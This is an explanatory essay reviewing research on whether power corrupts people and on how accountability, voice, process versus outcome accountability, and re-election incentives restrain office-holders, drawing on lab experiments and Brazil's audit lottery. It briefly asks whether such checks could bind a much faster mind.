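# Accountability and institutional checks on people in power, and whether they could bind a much faster mind

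## What does power do to people, and what can restrain it?

Managers who set pay, judges who pass sentence and mayors who award contracts all have power over other people. People have long worried that those with power will come to serve themselves. Plato wanted to bar from office anyone whom power would tempt, and the nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Since the 1970s psychologists have tried to test that claim in the laboratory, while economists and political scientists have studied the institutions meant to keep officials honest. Those institutions may one day have to deal with power-holders that are not people, including artificial minds that think much faster than anyone supervising them.

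Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, compared 23 definitions of power and defined it as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Discretion is the range of actions open to a person. The means can be pay, punishment, expertise or charm, and usually amount to control of something other people need. A power-holder is any person or system with power in this sense, whether a manager, a ruler or an AI agent (a program that pursues goals by acting on its own).

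Accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify their conduct to others, who may then reward or punish it. This expectation can influence how they behave before anyone questions them.

Four main things restrain people in power. The first is having to justify decisions to an audience. A head teacher who must explain to parents why she expelled one child and kept another will think about the explanation before she decides. The second is elections and term limits. A mayor who wants a second term has a reason to mend the roads during the first. The third is oversight bodies, which examine what power-holders do, as an auditor goes through a charity's receipts every year. The fourth is dependence on other people, which often arises without anyone designing it. A restaurant owner who bullies the cooks may have nobody to run the kitchen if they quit.

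### Does power change people or reveal them?

The leading account of what power does to a person is the approach theory, published in 2003 by the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. The theory holds that people with power live among rewards and opportunities, while people without it meet more threats, punishment and constraint (Guinote, 2017, *How Power Affects People*). Psychologists had already described two motivational systems that respond to such surroundings. The behavioural approach system moves a person towards rewards. The behavioural inhibition system works like an alarm, halting what the person is doing, raising vigilance and causing bad feelings.

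Keltner and colleagues proposed that power activates the approach system and lack of power the inhibition system. If so, powerful people should notice rewards more than threats, feel better, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. Of these effects, the loss of restraint is the one that matters for corruption, though it can also lead to harmless acts. In one experiment that Sturm and Antonakis describe, participants in positions of power were more likely to move an annoying fan without knowing whether they were allowed to.

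Powerful people may also pay less attention to others. The main explanation, which Guinote credits to the psychologist Susan Fiske, is that people watch those on whom their own outcomes depend in order to predict what they will do. A power-holder depends on fewer people and is often busy with other things. In the best-known demonstration, researchers asked participants to write the letter E on their own foreheads. Those made to feel powerful tended to write it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. But Sturm and Antonakis also cite studies in which power made people better at taking another's perspective, so this link is weaker than its fame suggests.

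Experiments on whether power corrupts go back to David Kipnis in 1972. Guinote credits him with introducing the practice of giving some participants a role that controls what others receive. Kipnis found that power gave people a sense of entitlement, and later argued that using it repeatedly inflates their opinion of themselves.

A rival view is that power mostly reveals what was already there. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) distinguished people with a communal orientation, who focus mainly on others' needs, from people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what they give and get. When given power, communal people acted more generously and exchange-oriented people served themselves. Sturm and Antonakis explain this pattern by the freedom that power brings, since personality influences behaviour more when people face few constraints. They also cite a 2012 survey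 of working adults, with a companion experiment on students, in which feeling powerful was associated with less self-interest among people for whom being moral was central to their self-image, and with more among people for whom it was not. *Cheating at the Top* (2021) found that trait dominance, a lasting tendency to seek control over others, explains dishonesty more consistently than power does.

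On both readings, power loosens restraint, but they differ on who needs watching. If power only reveals what people were already like, choosing the right people would prevent much of the abuse, and checks would matter mainly for those chosen badly. If it changes people who began decent, no selection procedure is enough. A fair test would be to measure people's honesty, give power to some of them at random, and see whether the honest ones stay honest.

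### Two experiments with real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran a test of this kind at a Swiss business school. They began with a simple model of a leader who decides how much to take:

U(x) = L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here x is the amount taken, L the leader's starting endowment, l the gain per unit taken, n the most that the social norm allows, and θ the discomfort from each unit taken beyond the norm. Up to n, taking causes the leader no discomfort. Beyond n, the leader keeps taking only if l is larger than θ. The key assumption is that θ shrinks as power, p, grows. An outside check would add a further penalty that does not rely on the leader's conscience.

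For their first study, the researchers recruited 478 students and picked 162 at random as leaders, each with either one follower or three. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with the followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise each follower by 20, or take 50 extra points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180. Both selfish options reduced the group's total, since the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

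With one follower and three options, the chance that a leader chose a selfish payout was 39%. Adding two followers raised it to 61%, adding a fourth option raised it to 59%, and doing both raised it to 78%. These are large effects for such small changes, but each may have a less sinister explanation. With three followers, the 60-point loss was only 20 points each, so the same selfish act did less harm to any one person, as Bendahan and colleagues point out. The fourth option tripled the prize, so leaders with more discretion also faced a bigger temptation.

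The second study added a norm and followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default split, 16% the generous one and 3% the selfish one, and the researchers announced the result. Then 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 were randomly chosen to gain two more followers in the second stage and the lucrative fourth option in the third, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options. Among leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Among the rest it stayed near 14%. Of the leaders who had not named the selfish split as the responsible choice,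 47% of those with low power never took a selfish payout in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power.

Leaders who had scored higher on honesty in a questionnaire weeks earlier took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that growing power affected them less than it affected others. That counts against the idea that selecting honest leaders is enough, although a sample of 168 could be too small to detect a modest protective effect. The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Power increased selfish choices at all levels of the hormone, but the effect was more than twice as strong in leaders one standard deviation above the average as in leaders one standard deviation below it. The researchers did not administer the hormone, so it may stand in for some other trait. Even so, the result gives some support to the "power reveals" view, because the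 effect of power depended partly on the leader's own traits.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the one-shot game with 445 business students at another European university. They tested separately whether having power over more people, or being able to do more to them, changes how people reason about right and wrong. They assigned 177 students to lead and analysed 149 of them, after excluding those who failed checks on their answers or sat in groups too small to keep them anonymous. Leaders first learned how many followers and options they had. Before choosing the payout, they worked through three unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and rated which considerations mattered. Each leader's moral reasoning score was the percentage of weight they gave to principles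 of justice and the common good.

Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower on moral reasoning than leaders with one, against an average of 39, but they did not pay themselves more. Leaders with a fourth option did pay themselves more, though their moral reasoning was no different. The table compares the choices with those from the Swiss game. The Swiss figures are predictions from a statistical model, and the others are shares calculated from the published counts.

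| Leader's situation | Selfish payouts, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish payouts, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The later experiment replicated the effect of wider discretion but not the effect of more followers. With only 30 to 43 leaders in each cell, it could have missed a moderate effect of followers, though its payouts show no sign of one. Giurge and colleagues also suggest that having more followers leads to selfish payouts indirectly, by making leaders' reasoning less principled. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the link appeared in a model they fitted after seeing the data and vanished in some of the alternative models.

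Neither game contained any of the four restraints. The leaders were anonymous, nobody could vote them out, no inspector would look at their choices and the followers had nothing to withhold. The percentages therefore measure how leaders behaved without these checks. The later experiment suggests that their absence matters. When the researchers added the leaders from the very small groups back into the analysis, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. Those leaders could perhaps have worked out who their followers were, and Giurge and colleagues wonder whether leaders who can identify their followers treat them better.

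### How solid is the field?

Only a minority of experiments give participants real control over other people's money. Researchers have more often assigned participants to play a manager or a subordinate, or asked them to recall a time when they had power over someone, as Galinsky et al. (2003) did in *From power to action*. Guinote judges that the various methods generally give similar results. Sturm and Antonakis are more doubtful, because participants who have just written about being powerful can guess what the experimenter hopes to see and may act accordingly. Lammers and colleagues (2017) found that recall's effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depend on how easily the memory comes to mind, which they offer as one reason why some attempts to repeat earlier findings have failed. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) distinguishes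 objective power, which comes with a position, from subjective power, which is a person's sense of having influence. Recall can produce only this sense, which may be mistaken.

Many experiments also lack a neutral comparison group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared people high in power only with people low in power. A difference between those groups might mean that power makes people bold or that powerlessness makes them timid, and researchers can't tell which without a neutral group. In more than half of these studies, the researchers still attributed the difference to high power.

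In the largest synthesis so far, *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and judged the approach theory well supported. Having power increased people's tendency to act more than lacking it reduced that tendency, and power influenced behaviour mostly through feelings rather than thoughts. However, combining the studies would not remove any bias they share, such as participants' wish to please the experimenter.

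Support for the theory is also not support for Acton's view that power tends to corrupt, because in this synthesis power encourages helping others and speaking up as well as aggression and sexual harassment. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey says "Power is like caffeine", meaning that it strengthens whatever tendencies would normally be there.

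A narrower meta-analysis is consistent with this. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) collected 106 effects from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that temporarily making people feel powerful had no significant effect on how much they helped others, whichever method the experimenters used. An average near zero could mean that power has no effect here, or that it makes some people kinder and others meaner and the two cancel out. The effect did vary with whether other people could see the act.

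Individual findings have also weakened when repeated. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether power makes people withhold useful information from their group. The correlation for this supposed corrupting effect was .24 in the first experiment, .14 in the second and .09 in the third.

Experiments with real stakes deserve the most weight in judging restraints, but there are few of them, and they used students as leaders and modest sums of money. They are decent evidence that people with more discretion and no one to answer to take more for themselves, on average. They do not establish that having more people under them has the same effect. Giurge and colleagues also cite a money-game experiment in which people with power were less selfish towards someone completely powerless than towards someone with a little power left. Evidence from real offices would be more telling,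 but the people inclined to abuse power may be the ones who seek it, which makes it hard to separate the effects of holding office from the traits of those who wanted it. There is at least one early sign that checks work. In an experiment that Sturm and Antonakis describe, powerful people made fewer self-serving decisions when they had to account for how they decided.

All of this evidence concerns people whose overseers think about as fast as they do. Suppose instead that a humanlike mind held power and thought tens to thousands of times faster than its overseers. It might be a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Which of the four restraints could still bind such a mind?

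## Does having to justify decisions make the powerful less self-serving?

Suppose a department head is dividing a bonus fund and knows that someone from another department will ask how she decided the split. If she considers keeping a third of the money, she has to imagine telling that person why. If every reason she can think of sounds weak, a smaller share becomes more appealing.

People who expect to have to justify a decision sometimes anticipate objections to it, which psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. Much of the early evidence for this came from Philip Tetlock, who found that people do it mainly when they are still undecided and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know their audience's views tend to save effort by adopting a position it will accept, while those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

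In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a 1999 research review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock described when expecting to be questioned is most likely to improve people's judgment. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason for asking. It should also ask how people reached their decision, not just whether it turned out well. These conditions prevent easier ways of coping. An informed audience is hard to bluff, for instance, and people who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves may simply defend what they did.

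These conditions concern the quality of people's thinking, but a leader can think carefully about how to keep more for himself. Whether having to justify decisions makes powerful people less selfish is a separate question. It may affect them more than others, because if power loosens restraint, as the approach theory holds, having to explain a decision may restore some of it, while people with little power are already cautious.

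### An interview about 420 points

*The Dark Side of Leadership* (Rus, 2009) tested this prediction on 82 business students. Each student believed they were leading three subordinates over a computer network, although the subordinates did not exist. The team had to rank twelve objects found after a plane crash in the desert, and the leader assigned the work and sent motivating emails. All leaders could evaluate their subordinates. Leaders with high power could use the evaluations to reprimand or fire people, while leaders with low power could only give feedback.

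Each leader then divided 420 points among the four team members. Each point was worth one entry in a lottery for several €50 prizes. Before dividing the points, some leaders, chosen at random, read that the experimenter would interview them afterwards about their reasons and the procedure they had followed, and was not interested in the actual split. The other leaders received no such message.

High-power leaders kept 149 points on average when they expected no interview and 121 when they expected one, which was 44 and 16 points more than an equal share of 105. Low-power leaders kept about 124 either way.

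The interview carried no threat of punishment, so if it caused the drop, having to give reasons was enough. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because each group had only about 20 leaders and the confidence interval for the drop among high-power leaders runs from 12 to 44 points. Rus did not measure what the leaders were thinking, so the claim that they rehearsed objections is only an inference. The message also told them to keep in mind why they were dividing the points as they did, which might have made them more careful even without an interviewer.

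Rus then surveyed 166 managers and supervisors in the United Kingdom, each with at least three direct subordinates. They rated how much influence they felt they had over their subordinates and how closely others at work held them to account. They also reported how often in the past year they had done eight self-serving things, such as taking credit for subordinates' work or blaming a subordinate for their own mistake. Managers who felt more accountable reported less of this behaviour, but only among those who felt more powerful.

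The survey's results fit the experiment's, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect. Conscientious managers may feel more answerable and also behave better, and people may not admit to stealing credit. Rus argues that a general habit of giving flattering answers could not by itself explain why the pattern appeared only among managers who felt powerful. Sense of power, accountability and their interaction together explained only about 8% of the variation in reported behaviour. Managers who felt more powerful also tended to feel more accountable, so power and scrutiny may often occur together in ordinary firms, whereas the experiment separated them.

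These figures come from the thesis, which reports two studies of accountability. The journal version, *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012), reports three studies and reaches the same conclusion.

### Rules that let subordinates object

The audience for a decision can also be the people it affects. Rus examined this in experiments on procedural justice, the rules for making decisions fairly. Such rules might require leaders to be consistent, correct mistakes and give those affected a say. The experiments focused on the last of these, which researchers call voice.

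In the first experiment, 101 students led imaginary teams much like those in the interview experiment and divided 500 points. Some learned that the rules let subordinates express satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the split, and others learned that the rules did not. Subordinates could not change the split either way, and no leader received candid feedback because the subordinates were imaginary. The table shows the average number of points leaders kept in both experiments.

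| Check | Leader's power | Kept without the check | Kept with the check | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about reasons | High | 149 | 121 | 105 |
| Interview about reasons | Low | 125 | 124 | 105 |
| Subordinates may comment | High | 207 | 165 | 125 |
| Subordinates may comment | Low | 177 | 170 | 125 |

Giving subordinates a voice roughly halved the amount that high-power leaders took beyond an equal share. These leaders also reported having thought more about their subordinates' interests, which accounted for most of the reduction in Rus's statistical model. But they reported this after dividing the points, so leaders who had taken less may simply have described themselves as more considerate.

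To test the explanation, Rus asked another 203 students to imagine heading a research department with 31 employees. After the employees' fixed salaries, about €677,000 remained in the budget. Each student decided how much of it to take as their own salary, and the rest went to the employees as bonuses. Before deciding, some students spent a minute imagining what their employees were thinking while they waited, and others spent it thinking about the decision itself.

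Among students who thought only about the decision, high-power heads took an average of €204,000 when subordinates had no voice and €109,000 when they had one. Among students who imagined their subordinates' thoughts, voice made no difference, and the average salary was about €114,000. This supports the idea that voice works by making leaders consider other people. It also bears on the doubt about the interview experiment, because high-power heads without the voice rule still took far more than the others after a minute of reflection. But the money was imaginary, and the salaries in that group varied so widely that a few very high ones could account for much of the gap.

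A survey of 340 British managers showed a similar pattern. More power went with more self-serving behaviour only among managers who worked under less fair procedures and were less inclined to take other people's perspectives. The survey has the same weaknesses as the one on accountability.

### Judging the method or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how you reached a decision, while outcome accountability means being judged only on how the decision turned out. Under process accountability, a fund manager might have to show why an investment suited a client, whereas under outcome accountability the manager would have to show a profit.

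The difference matters most under moral hazard, when one person makes a decision and others bear most of the losses if it goes wrong. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied this in financial decisions made with other people's money. In three studies with different tasks and samples, power made people more self-serving, but only when they did not have to justify how they made their decisions. Having to do so made people less self-serving and reduced the effect of power.

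Results make a poor test partly because reckless gambles often pay off. If a manager bets a client's savings on a coin toss, the bet will win half the time, and anyone who looks only at returns will then reward the manager for a bet that should never have happened. Asking how the manager made the decision allows someone to object whichever way the coin lands.

Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2024), in *Perilous and Unaccountable*, gave 210 American finance professionals choices of this sort. In one, a safe investment would earn the client $3,000 and the professional $450. A risky one had a 50% chance of earning the client $4,500 and the professional $1,130, and a 50% chance of earning both nothing. On average, the gamble was worth $750 less to the client and about $115 more to the professional. Taking the gamble broke no rules, unlike the cheating that other researchers have linked to dominance.

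Brady and colleagues examined whether the way people gain rank predicts who will take the gamble. Dominant people get their way through assertiveness, control and intimidation, while prestigious people gain influence because others admire their skill or knowledge. Among the finance professionals, each extra point on a seven-point dominance scale raised the odds of choosing the gamble by about half, but prestige had no clear effect.

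The researchers also asked 369 business students to imagine running a large company and choosing how to evaluate its employees. Students who had scored higher on dominance four weeks earlier leaned slightly more towards outcome accountability, which judges people by their results. Even a slight preference could matter, because leaders often decide which system their organisation uses. If dominant leaders also choose how others will judge them, they may pick the system that restrains them least.

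Brady and colleagues tested whether the type of accountability affected behaviour. They asked 972 people to play either a dominant or a prestigious leader, and told half to judge themselves by their methods and half by their results. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to take self-serving actions at others' expense. In one scenario, a thriving restaurant chain could claim government aid that struggling restaurants needed more.

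| Role | Judging themselves by method | Judging themselves by results |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious leader | 37 | 50 |
| Dominant leader | 58 | 66 |

(The article misprints the average for dominant leaders who focused on method. The figure of 58 follows from its regression.)

Focusing on method reduced selfish choices in both roles, but by less in the dominant one. The experiment is an imperfect test of accountability because participants only had to hold themselves to a standard, and nobody was going to question them. The instructions also encouraged selfishness in the dominant role by telling those participants to seize every opportunity and describing individual success as extremely important. In an earlier experiment with different instructions, playing a dominant leader raised the likelihood of selfish choices by only 3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant at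 the usual level.

Another of their experiments complicates the case against judging by results. It used a task from Pitesa and Thau in which participants imagined investing up to $1 million of a client's money, with an even chance of doubling or losing it. Some would earn a 20% commission if the investment succeeded and pay nothing if it failed. In this group, people in the dominant role invested $538,000 on average, compared with $404,000 for people given no role. Others also faced a 20% penalty for failure, and they invested less, averaging $337,000 in the dominant role and $304,000 with no role, a difference small enough to be chance. Consequences tied to results can therefore restrain people who share the losses as well as the gains, and outcome accountability seems most dangerous when decision-makers gain from success but lose little from failure.

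### When everyone knows what the audience wants

Some of the strongest doubts about process accountability come from Tetlock himself. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, accept that it does well in the laboratory, where people who have to explain their methods search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less likely to keep putting money into a failing project. But outcome accountability has done better on some tasks that call for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis, and it can push people to look for a better method when the established one is poor.

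But Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, nobody told participants what a good procedure looked like, so they had to find one that almost anyone would accept. This encouraged them to consider several points of view. Organisations usually have manuals, training and established customs. An official who knows what the auditors expect can follow the approved steps without thinking about whether they make sense, and if things go wrong, can say that they followed the procedure.

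Their second objection is that some of the apparent advantage of process accountability might come from being treated with respect. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interviewer who wanted to hear how they thought, which may have made them feel valued, while participants under outcome accountability often received only a bonus for good results. The same objection applies to Rus's interview message, which expressed interest in the leaders' reasons and offered them paper for notes. A suspicious manager who demands paperwork may get a different response. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy.

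Evidence from working professionals supports the worry about conformity. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) reviews research on how accountable people feel and also links accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

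Conforming to an audience's views is less of a problem when the aim is to restrain selfishness than when it is to improve judgment. If everyone in a firm thinks that managers should not take much more than their staff, a manager who conforms will take less, whether or not she has thought hard about it. The danger is that the audience may have bad standards. An enormous bonus would be easy to justify to a pay committee that regards such bonuses as normal.

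A more serious problem is that people can fake compliance. A personnel manager can fill in every form on fair hiring and still hire his friends. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Tetlock and others in which managers favoured outcome accountability for people they distrusted, apparently assuming that results are harder to fake than procedures. Politics influenced whom they distrusted. American liberals wanted companies judged by how many minority employees they hired and promoted, while conservatives wanted schoolteachers judged by their pupils' test scores.

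Managers also changed their minds selectively when they learned that people had cheated. When they heard that teachers had manipulated test scores, liberal managers tended to blame the system and favoured a shift towards process accountability, while conservative managers wanted stricter judgment by results. When personnel managers had manipulated hiring figures, the two sides swapped positions. So people's preference for one kind of accountability is poor evidence that it works better.

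The managers' instinct to judge distrusted people by results can be reconciled with the findings of Pitesa and Thau if process accountability depends on what the questioner can verify. In Rus's experiment, the computer recorded the split, so a leader could not lie to the interviewer about how many points he had taken. Real power-holders often control the records and may be the only people who know how they reached a decision. An audience that cannot check their explanation has to rely on results or on how plausible it sounds.

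Many organisations combine the two kinds of accountability. Some investment firms, for example, limit the risks their staff can take and reward them for returns within those limits. This should prevent the worst gambles while leaving people a reason to do well. Rus also thinks a combination is the most promising way to restrain powerful leaders, and warns that judging them by results alone might encourage them to treat subordinates as tools. But Patil and colleagues note that people facing two conflicting goals often pursue one and neglect the other. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, designing accountability so that people feel trusted and competent. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), in a chapter on holding analysts to account, calls for carefully controlled field trials before anyone adopts such systems widely.

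### How much of the evidence survives?

The fairly narrow claim that survives these objections is that people with power over others take less when they expect to explain a decision to someone who can see what they took. Respectful treatment alone cannot easily explain this, because then the low-power leaders in Rus's interview experiment should also have taken less, and they did not. They may have had little room to improve, since they already took only about 20 points more than an equal share. But in the voice experiment, low-power leaders took about 50 points more than an equal share, and letting subordinates comment reduced that by only 7 points. In both experiments, then, the check mainly affected leaders who could punish people.

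The evidence that process accountability works better than outcome accountability is reasonably good where people make risky decisions with others' money, because Pitesa and Thau found the same pattern with different tasks and samples. It is weaker elsewhere. Rus expected both kinds to reduce what powerful leaders take, but did not compare them experimentally. The interview in her experiment was about process, and her survey asked about both.

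There is even less evidence from people with great power. Rus cites a 1981 study in which Tetlock found that American presidents showed more complex thinking after they were elected than before. She attributes the change to presidents having to justify policies to many different groups. But candidates have good reasons to keep their message simple, which could also explain the change, and a president who sees more sides of a question is not necessarily more honest.

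This evidence also doesn't cover repeated questioning over time. The leaders in Rus's study divided the points once, for an interviewer whose views they did not know. A ruler or chief executive may face the same questioners for years and learn which answers satisfy them. According to Lerner and Tetlock, knowing this weakens one of the main reasons to think critically before deciding.

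## Do elections and term limits keep office-holders honest?

Voters can remove a leader from office, and that threat can restrain a mayor even if nobody ever asks her to explain herself. Term limits cap how long one person can hold power, so even a popular or well-connected office-holder must eventually leave. But they also weaken the restraint that elections provide, because a mayor who cannot run again no longer has to worry about being voted out.

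A simple model makes the conflict precise. Suppose a mayor can gain an amount g by doing something corrupt, such as steering a contract to a friend. Leaving aside conscience and the law, she takes it if

g > Δp × δ × V

Here Δp is how much the act would lower her chance of re-election, V is what another term is worth to her, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts that value because she has to wait for it. (The wait is in calendar years, though a much faster mind would live through far more subjective time before the vote.)

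If another term is worth $500,000 to an office-holder, she discounts it by a fifth, and a corrupt contract would cut her chance of re-election from 60% to 30%, then awarding the contract carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $120,000. In her first term, she would turn down a kickback of $100,000 but accept one of $150,000. In her last permitted term, she has no chance of re-election to lose, so she would accept both, which is known as the final-term problem. Conscience or fear of prosecution may still stop her, and a fuller model would include these deterrents.

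Elections can also improve who holds office, but they do this less well when they get more corrupt politicians to behave in their first term. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, use a model in which some politicians are honest, others are corrupt, and voters see only whether policy turned out well. A corrupt mayor behaves in his first term if what he could steal now is worth less than what he expects from a second term, including what he will steal then. Suppose half of all mayors are honest and 60% of the corrupt ones behave until they are re-elected. Out of 100 mayors, voters would keep 50 honest ones and 30 corrupt ones, so about 63% of second-term mayors would be honest. If every corrupt mayor behaved at first, voters could not tell the two kinds apart and the share would stay at 50%.

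### Brazil's audit lottery

To test the model, researchers need to know how much politicians steal, but politicians try to hide this. Many earlier studies relied on surveys of how corrupt people thought their governments were. Better data became available in Brazil from 2003, when a federal agency, the Controladoria Geral da União, began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery.

An earlier version of the paper (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) describes the procedure. Officials drew the names of municipalities in Brasília alongside the national lotteries, and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. Ten to 15 auditors then spent about a week in each municipality. They went through the accounts for federal money, checked that public works existed and heard complaints from residents. In Itapetinga, Bahia, 12 of 16 calls for bids to supply school lunches attracted a single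 bid. The municipality had posted each call an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother answered in time.

The lottery prevented the agency from targeting its enemies or sparing its friends, but it did not randomise which mayors could run again. Since a constitutional amendment in 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two consecutive terms, so some audited mayors could seek re-election and others could not. These two groups might differ in other ways.

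Ferraz and Finan read the reports on the 2001–2004 term and added up the money involved in rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices. They compared mayors in the same state whom the agency had audited at the same time. Mayors who could run again had misappropriated a 27% smaller share of the audited federal money than those who could not. In an average municipality, which received about $2 million, the difference was about $55,000.

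Second-term mayors have won twice, so they may be more skilled, both at politics and at theft. To test whether this explained the gap, Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the gap remained. It also remained when they compared places where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with places where the incumbent had barely lost. In races that close, it is nearly chance whether the next mayor is in a first or second term.

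Mayors might also learn to steal with practice. Ferraz and Finan could not rule this out, but the gap persisted when they compared mayors with equal political experience. They also looked at violations that voters would rarely notice. Practice should increase these too, whereas the re-election incentive should hardly affect them, and the data fitted the re-election explanation. First-term mayors were also better at attracting federal grants for public works, and their advantage grew as the election approached.

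The gap was larger where elections were competitive. This fits the model, because a mayor with a comfortable lead risks little by stealing. The gap was also larger in municipalities without local media, at 9 percentage points, and small where there were local media or a public prosecutor. This is more surprising, because informed voters should punish theft more, which would widen the gap. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors also restrained second-term mayors, so the prospect of re-election made less difference.

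Some political scientists doubt that voters know enough to discipline office-holders. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* quotes Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who describe election outcomes as "essentially random choices among the available parties". But voters in Brazil did respond to evidence of corruption. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) cites an earlier study by Ferraz and Finan in which publishing such evidence reduced a mayor's likelihood of re-election by 17%.

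### An effect that disappeared for eight years

Ferraz and Finan studied a single term of office. Dahis and colleagues extended the analysis to 2015, by which time the agency had held 40 lotteries and produced 2,197 audit reports totaling about 185,000 pages. They used GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to code the reports. For most questions, software found the most relevant passages in a report, and the model answered from those. The questions covered how much money had gone missing in each of the three ways Ferraz and Finan counted, how many cases there were, and how much money the auditors had examined.

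GPT-4's figures for the share of money involved in corruption correlated at 0.44 to 0.47 with figures from researchers who had coded reports by hand. The hand-coded figures correlated with one another at only 0.48 to 0.71. Careful readers disagree about what counts as corruption in an auditor's report because deciding takes judgment.

The table compares mayors who could run again with those who could not, after Dahis and colleagues adjusted for the mayor's characteristics, party, state and audit round.

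| Measure of corruption | Average | Difference for first-term mayors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report contains any corruption | 77% | 4.7 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Share of audited money involved | 2.7% | 0.15 percentage points lower | No |
| Number of cases | 1.2 | 0.15 lower | No |

The middle row, which uses the measure closest to the original one, implies a reduction of about 6% instead of 27%. The only significant result is on a measure that GPT-4 coded less reliably, where its answers correlated at just 0.35 with Ferraz and Finan's. Random coding errors, though, are more likely to hide a real difference between mayors than to create a false one. When Dahis and colleagues compared places where the incumbent had narrowly won or lost, first-term mayors again looked slightly less corrupt, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

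The new coding was not the main reason for the weaker result. For audits in 2003 and 2004, GPT-4 and two sets of human coders all found less corruption among first-term mayors. That gap almost vanished for the two terms from 2005 to 2012 but was large again from 2013 to 2015.

Dahis and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was that newcomers elected in 2000 may have been unusually good, because incumbent mayors could run again for the first time that year and the newcomers had often beaten one. But first-term mayors elsewhere in the data were no less corrupt if they had won when the incumbent was eligible to run. Second-term mayors also did not become more concerned with protecting their reputations for a later career. About 13% of those elected in 2000 ran for higher office after finishing their term, and the share did not rise afterwards.

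One explanation with some support is that the Workers' Party, which doubled its number of mayors after winning the presidency in 2002, may have recruited candidates in a hurry and screened them badly. Its first-term mayors looked more corrupt than those of other parties between 2005 and 2012, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the hand-coded datasets.

The researchers also found that mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to be prosecuted within five years than those elected in 2000, and that the likelihood fell sharply for those elected in 2012. Mayors face the threat of prosecution in both terms. If that threat added an expected cost of $200,000 to the earlier example, the mayor would refuse any kickback below $320,000 in her first term and below $200,000 in her second. If nearly all the kickbacks on offer were smaller than $200,000, she would behave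 the same way in both terms. This explanation fits the timing well, but there are only four terms to compare, and anything else that rose and fell over those years would fit too.

If that is right, the law may have kept office-holders honest in the years without a gap, as elections had before. The size of the re-election effect in one place and period would then be a poor guide to its size in others.

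### Better incentives or better politicians?

Research on American governors produced a similar puzzle two decades earlier. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those barred by term limits. Taxes and spending changed when a limit was binding and a Democrat held office. Besley and Case concluded that this created a fiscal cycle, which lowered state income when the limit was binding. Term-limited governors generally taxed and spent more. But when Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s in a 2003 paper, the difference faded and even reversed. They suspected they had left out an important variable.

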